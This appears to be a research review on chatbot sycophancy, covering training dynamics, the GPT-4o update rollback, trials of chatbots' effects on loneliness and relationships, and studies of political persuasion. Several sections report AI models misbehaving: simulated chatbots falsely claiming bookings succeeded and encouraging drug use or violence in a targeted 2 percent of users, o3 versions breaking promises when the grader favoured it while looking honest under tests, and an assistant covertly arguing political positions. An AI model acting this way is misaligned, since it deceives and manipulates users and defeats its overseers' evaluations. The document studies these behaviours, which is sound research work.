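Choosing the highest-scoring version still benefits users if flattery harms them less than it raises the score, meaning c is below 1. If c is above 1, trying more versions makes the winner worse for users even as its score rises. The threshold is 1 here because V and F have the same variance. In general it is Var(V)/Var(F). If a team has already made most of the useful improvements and its versions now differ mainly in tone, Var(V) might be only a quarter of Var(F), and selection would then harm users whenever c is above 0.25.

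### Selection during training

OpenAI compared only a handful of versions in its A/B test, but reinforcement learning had already selected among a vast number of responses. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait that depends only on the text of a prompt and response, the equation is:

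change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in a response, and ω is the factor by which one training step changes that response's probability. If flattering responses tend to get higher rewards for any reason, even if the reward wasn't designed to measure flattery, ω and s have a positive covariance and flattery becomes more common.

Suppose 20 percent of responses are flattering, and a training step multiplies the probability of each response by a factor ω, which is 1.2 for flattering responses and 0.95 for the others. The average of ω is 1, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. The covariance between ω and flattery is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so the share of flattering responses rises by 4 percentage points, to 24 percent. If each later step multiplies the odds of flattery by the same ratio, 1.2/0.95, the share reaches 72 percent after ten steps in total.

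Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included an answer suggested by another person, and the model got a reward only for answering correctly. In some runs, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. This happened in no runs when the suggestions were right 10 or 25 percent of the time during training, in one run in three when they were right half of the time, and in two runs in three when they were right 75 or 90 percent of the time. A random guess among four options is right 25 percent of the time, so following suggestions earns more reward than guessing only when the suggestions are right more often than that.

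This is a narrow kind of sycophancy, and the model was tiny by current standards. But runs with the same settings differed, which makes the result of training hard to predict. The Price equation closely accounted for the changes in each run after the fact, but, as the researchers point out, it doesn't forecast what the next steps will do.

### When 2 percent of users reward bad advice

The arithmetic models followed suggestions from everyone, but a chatbot that learns something about each user could flatter only those who respond well to it. Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed in simulations that training could produce such a chatbot. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down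 ratings from users played by other language models.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent, because they rewarded that support. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

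The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2 percent of users reward such encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognize the 2 percent from background information in the conversation and encouraged harmful behaviour among them, while giving everyone else appropriate answers. In the main version, the background implied that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but other cues produced the same result.

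An ordinary A/B test would be a poor way to find this. If the harmful replies lower the wellbeing of the susceptible 2 percent of users by 10 points, average wellbeing falls by only 0.2 points, while the average rating goes up because those users like the replies. The model that targeted these users also scored about the same as the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

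Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data, even as 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk people out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

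The simulations involved no real users, and the researchers decided what the simulated ones would reward, so the results can't be used to estimate how many people would give a thumbs-up to encouragement they later regret. The simulations did show that training can find a small group of such people if one exists, and that average scores can hide it.

### Siding with the grader

The GPT-4o update rewarded approval directly. Research from 2026 examines a more general possibility, that a model learns to pursue whatever it predicts will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. This tendency is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that serves its developers.

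*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers took saved intermediate versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty, while the other's reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

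| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader favoured finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader favoured honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers repeated the procedure with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader over users or company leaders rose during training. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and company leaders, the preference for one over the other changed much less.

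The 9 percent figure matters most for testing because the late version, after learning that the grader rewards honesty, usually kept its promise and would have looked trustworthy to an evaluator. Højmark and colleagues argue that good scores on alignment tests may therefore not distinguish a reliable model from one that adjusts its behavior to what the test rewards.

Their results come from coding tasks, the upward trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and safety training might have changed the outcome. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed replication on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. With one positive and one negative case, a developer can't assume that either result will hold for a new training run.

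*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Measuring these pressures would let researchers test explanations that they have so far mostly argued about in words. For example, Højmark and colleagues suggest that training favors reward-seeking because following the grader's preferences earns high scores in many kinds of task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

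In a hypothetical example, training lasts 1,000 steps, and each step multiplies the frequency of a successful strategy by 1.01 relative to unsuccessful ones. A trick that works in only one kind of task starts out 10,000 times as common as a general strategy that works in all of them.

If every step uses the trick's kind of task, both strategies grow at the same rate and the trick stays 10,000 times as common. If the developer spreads the steps evenly over 100 kinds of task, the trick grows in only ten steps, by a factor of about 1.1. The general strategy grows by a factor of about 21,000 and ends up nearly twice as common. The example assumes that success in one kind of task strengthens the general strategy in all the others, which may be only partly true in real training.

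Agreeing with the user could be a general strategy of this kind, because it can earn a thumbs-up whether the conversation is about a poem, a business plan or a family quarrel. If so, collecting ratings from more kinds of conversation would strengthen sycophancy instead of averaging it out. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with this idea but doesn't test it.

### Did live use catch the problem?

OpenAI says its evaluations can't catch everything and that real-world use helps the company spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone. On this view, the release served as the last stage of testing. Users found a fault that every earlier check had missed, and the company recognized it within three days and could reverse the change quickly because it had kept the old version. Delaying every update for months of study would also make people wait longer for real improvements.

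OpenAI deserves credit for reversing the update quickly, but releasing it in stages didn't limit the damage. The small A/B test was the stage meant to do that, and its results were favourable. The rollout then went from its first users to all of them in about a day, so OpenAI recognized the problem only after everyone had been exposed to it.

HH was also easy to catch because its flattery was crude. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG, the version OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. It had been in use for about a month, since late March, without causing a rollback. OpenAI kept it partly because earlier versions were worse at maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI did not release a less sycophantic default model, GPT-5, until August.

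During that spring and summer, some people talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show a kind of harm that a few days of complaints about flattery would miss, because people who believe a chatbot when it calls them a genius have no reason to complain. The cases don't establish how many crises the chatbot caused, since some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway.

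Rare harms would be hard to detect even if a company looked for them. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test with 100,000 users per group, that is 70 people per group. If a new version raised the number to 84, an increase of a fifth, the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the company would need about 620,000 users in each group. It would also have to search conversations for signs of distress, which OpenAI wasn't yet doing in early 2025.

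Slow harms are also hard to trace to a particular version. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks on average. A harm that takes six months to develop would appear two or three versions later, when comparing the current version with the previous one might show no difference.

Warnings from slower research also had less influence than live metrics. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that safety researchers found poor outcomes among the heaviest users and proposed prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects.

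Quick reactions from users can count against a safer model. Outside experts judged GPT-5 better at handling mental health problems, but some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

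## Chatbots and users' social lives: one conversation, three weeks, one year

The ratings that misled OpenAI about its April 2025 update measured what users thought of ChatGPT, not how they got on with other people afterwards. Several research teams have since asked people about their friends, partners and loneliness after they talked to a chatbot. The studies last from a few minutes to a year, so short-term results can be compared with long-term ones.

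### One conversation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

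People who got approval felt more in the right and were less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Their willingness was 28 and 21 percent lower in the imagined disputes and 10 percent lower in the real ones. The effect may be smaller for real conflicts because people know more about them than the chatbot does. Approval also raised intentions to return to an AI by 13 percent in both experiments that compared those intentions.

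These experiments compared approval with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from the criticism the other group received. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one instead. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation about a conflict with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the two teams measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which would make a neutral chatbot harder to distinguish from a sycophantic one.

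Ibrahim and colleagues did find effects on what people expected from their friends and family. In another one-session experiment, 592 people described a problem, named someone they would normally discuss it with and then talked to one of the two chatbots. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to feel understood by the person they had named (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

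These answers suggest two predictions about longer use. If people feel they have talked enough, they might spend less time with others. If being understood seems to take more effort, they might enjoy that time less. A one-session experiment can't test either prediction, because participants don't see their friends before it ends.

### A week of conversations

People can feel less lonely after every chat with a chatbot even if their usual level of loneliness does not fall. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports that people consistently felt less lonely after using a companion app over a week. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a daily chat lowers someone's loneliness by 5 points for an hour, but their usual level rises by 0.2 points a day because they go out less. After four weeks they are 5.6 points lonelier than at the start, though every before-and-after comparison has shown the same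 5-point improvement. To detect the rise, researchers need a control group and a measure of loneliness taken once the chat's effect has worn off.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people through five daily conversations about relationships, of 15 to 20 minutes each. It randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. One kept no information about the user, one received summaries of their earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

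Personalization mattered less than the researchers had expected. With all three chatbots, people felt closer to the AI each day and rated it as more competent and useful. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, and neither kind of personalization changed that rate significantly.

The first day's results alone would have been misleading about people's willingness to follow the chatbots' advice. People with the personalized chatbots were initially less inclined to follow it, by 0.34 points with the memory version and 0.39 with the questionnaire version. By the fifth day, the questionnaire version's deficit had shrunk by about half. Remembered conversations can't explain the first-day difference, because the memory version had no earlier conversations to draw on. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the model's instructions for personalizing its replies.

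Over several sessions, the number of personal details in people's messages also grew faster with the memory version than with the chatbot that kept no information. People's own ratings of how much they disclosed showed no such difference.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute most of the changes to repeated exposure, but they randomized only the personalization. The study gave everyone five conversations, each on a different topic, and the analysis covers only people who completed all five. Growing closeness could partly reflect the later topics or answering the same questions every day. The same is true of one of the more worrying results, that users of two of the three chatbots became less comfortable asking other people for advice. The study had no group without a chatbot, which would have shown how much these answers change anyway.

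### Two and three weeks

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned first-year students to text daily with a chatbot called Sam, to text with a student they didn't know, or to write a one-sentence diary entry. The students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15, according to UBC Psychology's piece of the same title.

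Loneliness fell among students who texted with a stranger but not among those who texted with the chatbot Sam. That group did no better than the students who wrote in a diary. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the strangers' did, so anyone who judged the partners by their messages would have expected the opposite result. Li thinks the students also needed to give support, and a chatbot doesn't need any.

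Ibrahim and colleagues' longest experiment tested the effects of sycophantic chatbots. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no assigned chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations, many about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Each week, participants rated how likely they were to seek advice from the chatbot and from people close to them. Their ratings favoured people by 0.37 points less, on a seven-point scale, with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, so a one-week study would have predicted the three-week result well.

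Only one of the two predictions from the one-session experiment held. People with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one, but they were less satisfied with their social interactions. They rated them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, the average person in the sycophantic group would be at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group.

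The researchers listed satisfaction before the study began, but only as an exploratory outcome, so the result needs replication. Ibrahim and colleagues think people became less satisfied because the chatbot seemed to understand them almost as well as their friends did. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. In their statistical analysis, this narrower gap accounts for 41 percent of the drop in satisfaction. But the researchers randomized only which chatbot people used, so the analysis doesn't establish that the narrower gap caused the drop. People who were having a bad month with their friends would report both a narrow gap and low satisfaction.

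### A month

Over four weeks, a chatbot's appeal and people's attachment to it can move in opposite directions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Llama, an open model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers had found a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to relationship-seeking, such as sharing feelings and showing personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of this direction to make five versions of the model, from very warm to very cold.

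After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage was 4 points. People had grown a little tired of the warm versions and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the brief ratings typically used to train models overestimate how much people will like such warmth in the long run. A company that relied on first impressions would have correctly predicted that the warm versions would stay ahead, but would have overestimated their later advantage almost threefold.

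Other differences grew. Some participants discussed personal topics and others discussed British politics, again by random assignment.

| Difference, in points out of 100 | Start of the month | End of the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found warm versions, compared with cold ones | 11 | 4 |
| Reliance on the chatbot after personal conversations, compared with political ones | 7.2 | 10.1 |
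| Comfort in disclosing personal information, same comparison | 4.2 | 9.3 |

Ratings of helpfulness, by contrast, hardly differed between warm and cold versions at any point in the month.

Each week, people also reported more sadness when their conversations ended, especially with the warm versions. Most of this increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. The increase might not have appeared at all in a three-week study of a chatbot that remained available.

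Participants in this trial felt less understood by the AI as the month went on, whereas those in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment felt more understood over three weeks. The two teams used different models and questions, and Kirk and colleagues' measure also covered how connected people felt to the chatbot. So a trend found in one study may go in the opposite direction with another chatbot.

To separate the effect of repeated use from that of a single conversation, Kirk and colleagues recruited another 1,506 people who talked to the AI once and answered the final questions a month later. The month of conversations did not detectably improve people's psychological or social health.

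### Five minutes and twenty-eight days

OpenAI and MIT ran another four-week trial, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the assigned topic nor the mode (text or one of two kinds of voice) significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. According to a summary in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less over the month. Those who used the chatbot longer were lonelier. But the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so neither pattern establishes what the chatbot caused.

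The trial did not detectably change participants' loneliness, but a later analysis found a change in whom they said they would choose to talk to about personal issues, which the first paper hadn't covered (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*). Among participants assigned to personal topics, the share who would choose AI rose from 31.6 to 43.2 percent, and the share who would choose a person fell from 82.6 to 72.3 percent. (They could choose both.) Among those free to choose their topics, the share rose from 24.9 to 34.4 percent for AI and fell from 80.5 to 75.1 percent for a person. Neither share changed much among those assigned to non-personal topics.

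Shi and colleagues had found a similar shift after five minutes of conversation. In two experiments, people described an emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger, assigned at random. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who talked to a person.

The short experiments predicted the direction of the month-long change, but apparently for a different reason. Based on the group sizes implied by the published statistical tests, about 68 percent of the people assigned to the AI had wanted an AI from the start, as had about 62 percent of those assigned to a person. After five minutes of conversation, that share had risen by only about 2 points in the AI group and fallen by about 17 in the other. Most of the resulting gap came from people who found talking to a stranger better than they had feared, and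 in particular found the stranger less judgmental than expected. That can't explain the month-long result, because nobody in that trial was assigned to talk to a person.

### More conversations, more loneliness

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) report a large French trial. They asked a randomly chosen half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual, which provided a comparison that the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked. At the end, the group asked to talk to AI was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the other half, and ate more dinners alone.

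Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that, in a trial of 12,365 people, the treated group rated its AI conversations as more pleasant, on average, than the control group did. A company that asked for a rating after each chat would have recorded a success. Fréget suggests that some conversations may prolong brooding and leave people less inclined to go out or call someone.

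The French trial's size helps to explain why others missed such an effect. According to its registration, the researchers expected to be able to detect a difference as small as 0.06 standard deviations. The OpenAI and MIT trial assigned about 330 people to each topic, so it could reliably detect only differences between two topics of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, before any gain in precision from adjusting for earlier answers. An effect that is clear in a trial as large as the French one can still be too small for most individuals to notice.

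The French participants had their conversations because the researchers asked them to. Someone who looks for a personal topic every evening to meet a target may dwell on problems they would otherwise have forgotten. People who turn to a chatbot only when they need to talk might react differently, or more strongly if they come to depend on it.

### Fourteen days without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers could see from participants' accounts whether they had used ChatGPT on another device. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3 percent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

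The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, and had contact with more people. The difference in time spent socializing averaged 0.13 standard deviations and was not quite significant, but it grew by 0.024 a day. If the growth was linear, the difference would have been close to zero at first and about 0.29 after two weeks, so an experiment lasting two or three days would probably not have detected this difference.

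In their written answers, some people said they had asked family, friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI. Zhao and colleagues therefore suspect that using AI for practical questions removes small occasions to talk to other people. Working time didn't change significantly.

Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. People who had given up AI for longer now also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, although neither difference had been significant when the experiment ended. These differences may be slow effects, as the researchers suggest, or partly chance, since only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. The two-week group also said they were still using AI less, but there was no significant difference in the usage records that some participants shared.

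The payments complicate the comparison. People in the two-week group got an $80 bonus if they complied, while the other group got $5.71. This may be why 86 percent of the first group but only 74 percent of the second completed the experiment's final survey. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the uneven dropout and got similar results, but they could adjust only for what they knew about the people who left. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes those who depend on it most.

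The French and American results may reflect different effects, because one trial added personal conversations while the other removed mostly practical ones. Removing a system also doesn't necessarily undo the effects of introducing it, as the experiment on X's feeds suggested. Loneliness fell more during the two weeks among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer than among newer users, while daily hours of use made no difference. This could be because the effect builds up over months, or because people who signed up early differ in other ways.

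### A year

No published experiment has controlled people's chatbot use for a year, so evidence on longer periods comes from surveys of people who choose how much to use them. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults for twelve months. The participants lived in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia and answered four surveys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

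The answer depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. People who increased their use of chatbots for company tended to become lonelier afterwards, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. Chatbot use didn't significantly predict a later decline on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Folk and Dunn advise against strong conclusions because their analyses were exploratory.

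Unlike a single survey, repeated surveys can establish which change came first. They also cover voluntary use over a longer period than any trial has. But both changes could still have a common cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a break-up leads people to spend two more hours a week with a chatbot right away and makes them one point lonelier a few months later, when their friends stop checking on them. Each additional hour of chatbot use then predicts half a point more loneliness later, even if the chatbot has no effect.

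This makes the panel a weak test of whether the month-long trials predict what happens over a year. The single question gave a result in the same direction as the French one, but the broader measure did not. The broader measure could have missed a small effect.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and followed up about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. However, only 37 percent answered the second survey. Half of the original participants had already used the service for more than a year, so the study couldn't observe how their lives changed when they began. The sample also left out anyone who had tried the service and left within a month.

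### Paid users and chatbots that stay the same

Most of the trials paid people to keep to a schedule, which makes it harder to predict what happens when use is voluntary. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, someone who grew bored with the warm chatbot still had to talk to it the next weekday. If use were voluntary, bored users would leave and attached users might talk for hours, so the average effect of ten minutes a day could poorly predict the effect on either group.

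In two of the studies, the chatbots also stayed the same while people's reactions changed. Ibrahim and colleagues used one version of GPT-4o with fixed instructions, and Kirk and colleagues kept each participant's level of warmth constant. The French and deactivation trials involved commercial products that their makers may have updated, but neither trial can isolate the effect of an update. None of these experiments retrained a chatbot on its participants' ratings and then had them use the retrained version.

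Such training would probably make chatbots more sycophantic. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They chose it because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to, not because its advice was more useful.

Training a chatbot on user ratings may make it warmer only up to a point. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found moderately warm versions the most appealing, and the warmest put them off. But moderate warmth also produced the strongest attachment, so stopping at the most popular level would not avoid that effect. The most popular level is also an average. A chatbot that adapted to each user could identify the people who want much more warmth, as the simulated chatbots in Williams and colleagues' study identified the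 few users who rewarded bad advice.

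## Political persuasion by chatbots: from a paid conversation to an election

Unlike the chatbots in the loneliness trials, those in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) were trained to change the outcome that the researchers measured, which was how far people's opinions moved. But the training aimed at persuasion only within single conversations that people were paid to have. In an election, nobody pays voters to listen, and several sides compete to persuade them.

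### Training a chatbot to persuade

The experiments took place between December 2024 and May 2025 and included 76,977 British adults from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The models argued for positions on 707 issues. On average, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

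To make the chatbots more persuasive, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, which predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the open models' effect of 7.3 points, and 0.6 points to the commercial models' effect of 9.8. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added 0.4 points.

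The more persuasive chatbots were usually less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Choosing replies with the reward model also lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. The errors themselves probably didn't persuade people, since telling a model to invent information led to more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive. Like the extra goodbyes from Meta's chatbot, the errors seem to have been a side effect of pursuing something else.

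Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most effective settings would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

One month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect. But this follow-up came from the first experiment, before the researchers had trained any model to persuade, so it can't show whether the optimized replies had equally lasting effects.

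### Candidates and petitions

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes other experiments, in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which a short chat with a chatbot moved potential voters towards the candidate they liked less. This happened even before the 2024 US presidential election, when pro-Trump chatbots talked to Harris voters and pro-Harris chatbots talked to Trump voters. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear whether the results would hold in a real campaign.

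Changing opinions and getting people to act may also require different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked British adults to sign real petitions after talking to a chatbot. In the second of two experiments, persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of eight strategies, the one based on facts about the issue was the most effective at changing opinions but the least effective at getting signatures.

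In the first petition experiment, the researchers compared 15 combinations of models and conversation types. The effects on opinions and on signatures had a correlation of 0.05. With 15 data points, the margin of error runs from about −0.5 to +0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible. But a team that trains a chatbot on opinion change can't assume that it will also get better at winning votes. Opinion change is a surrogate, and like the engagement measures that platforms use to predict retention, it may improve without improving the outcome it stands for.

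### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) make the most direct comparison between a paid conversation and everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups kept an unmodified assistant, and one of these groups had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

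The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. These effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a hypothetical vote for a basic income of $1,500 a month. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was growing.

The comparison slightly favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If 36 to 42 percent of that effect lasted a month, as in the British experiments, the remaining effect would still be about four times as large as the covert effect.

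Opportunities to mention basic income were rarer than expected, even though participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the treated group had encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's assistant, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end.

The rarity of persuasive mentions explains only part of the difference. Among people who completed the final survey, the covert instruction raised the share who got at least one such mention by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected opinions only through these mentions, its effect on the people it reached was about 0.07 standard deviations. Limited reach halved the average effect, and the covert mentions were only about a fifth as persuasive as the open conversation. They were also shorter, with a median of 54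 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

A company could argue more openly, but users might object. Even the covert version made people rate the assistant as more biased and say they were less willing to keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations. They didn't use it less during the study, but the payments gave them a reason to continue.

### From a conversation to a vote

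Predicting a chatbot's effect on an election also requires knowing who would talk to it and for how long, how much of the persuasive effect would last, and how much of it rival campaigns would cancel out.

Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics accounted for only about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026. Only 3 percent of these political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. State primaries raised the share of political conversations by about 20 percent. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 percent of American conversations in the last week of September.

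People who do start a conversation may be willing to continue. Participants in the *Science* experiments averaged seven exchanges, though they could stop after two and still be paid. But they had signed up for a paid task, and many had probably set aside time for it.

How much of the effect lasts until election day depends on how it fades. If it fades exponentially and 40 percent remains after one month, 16 percent remains after two. If part of the change is permanent, the share remaining after two months could still be close to 40 percent. A single follow-up can't distinguish these possibilities.

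*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The first campaign to replace its volunteers with chatbots could therefore gain an advantage, which would shrink once its rivals did the same. An experiment with one persuader can't measure this equilibrium effect.

These steps can be combined in a formula:

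votes gained = N × r × e × k × s × (1 − c)

Here N is the number of voters, r is the share who start a conversation, and e is the share of them whose vote would change after a full conversation like the ones in the experiments. Of this effect, k is the share that remains when people leave early, s is the share that lasts until election day, and c is the share that rivals cancel. The following example uses invented values.

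| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | | 1,000,000 people |
| Start a conversation | 5% | 50,000 people |
| Would change their vote after a full conversation | 10% | 5,000 votes |
| Effect that remains when people leave early | 50% | 2,500 votes |
| Effect that lasts until election day | 40% | 1,000 votes |
| Effect that rivals don't cancel | 40% | 400 votes |

An effect of 10 points per conversation shrinks to a gain of 0.04 points in the election. If all 400 people switch from one of two candidates to the other, the winner's lead changes by 0.08 points.

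Doubling r, e, k or s doubles the result, so the most important input is the one with the widest plausible range. The next table changes one input at a time, again with invented ranges.

| Input | Low and high values | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|
| Start a conversation | 0.1% to 50% | 8 to 4,000 |
| Would change their vote after a full conversation | 3% to 15% | 120 to 600 |
| Effect that remains when people leave early | 20% to 100% | 160 to 800 |
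| Effect that lasts until election day | 20% to 60% | 200 to 600 |
| Effect that rivals don't cancel | 0% to 100% | 0 to 1,000 |

Exposure has by far the widest range, because a campaign's chatbot might reach almost no voters and a popular assistant might reach half of them. Competition can reduce the gain to zero, however large the other inputs are.

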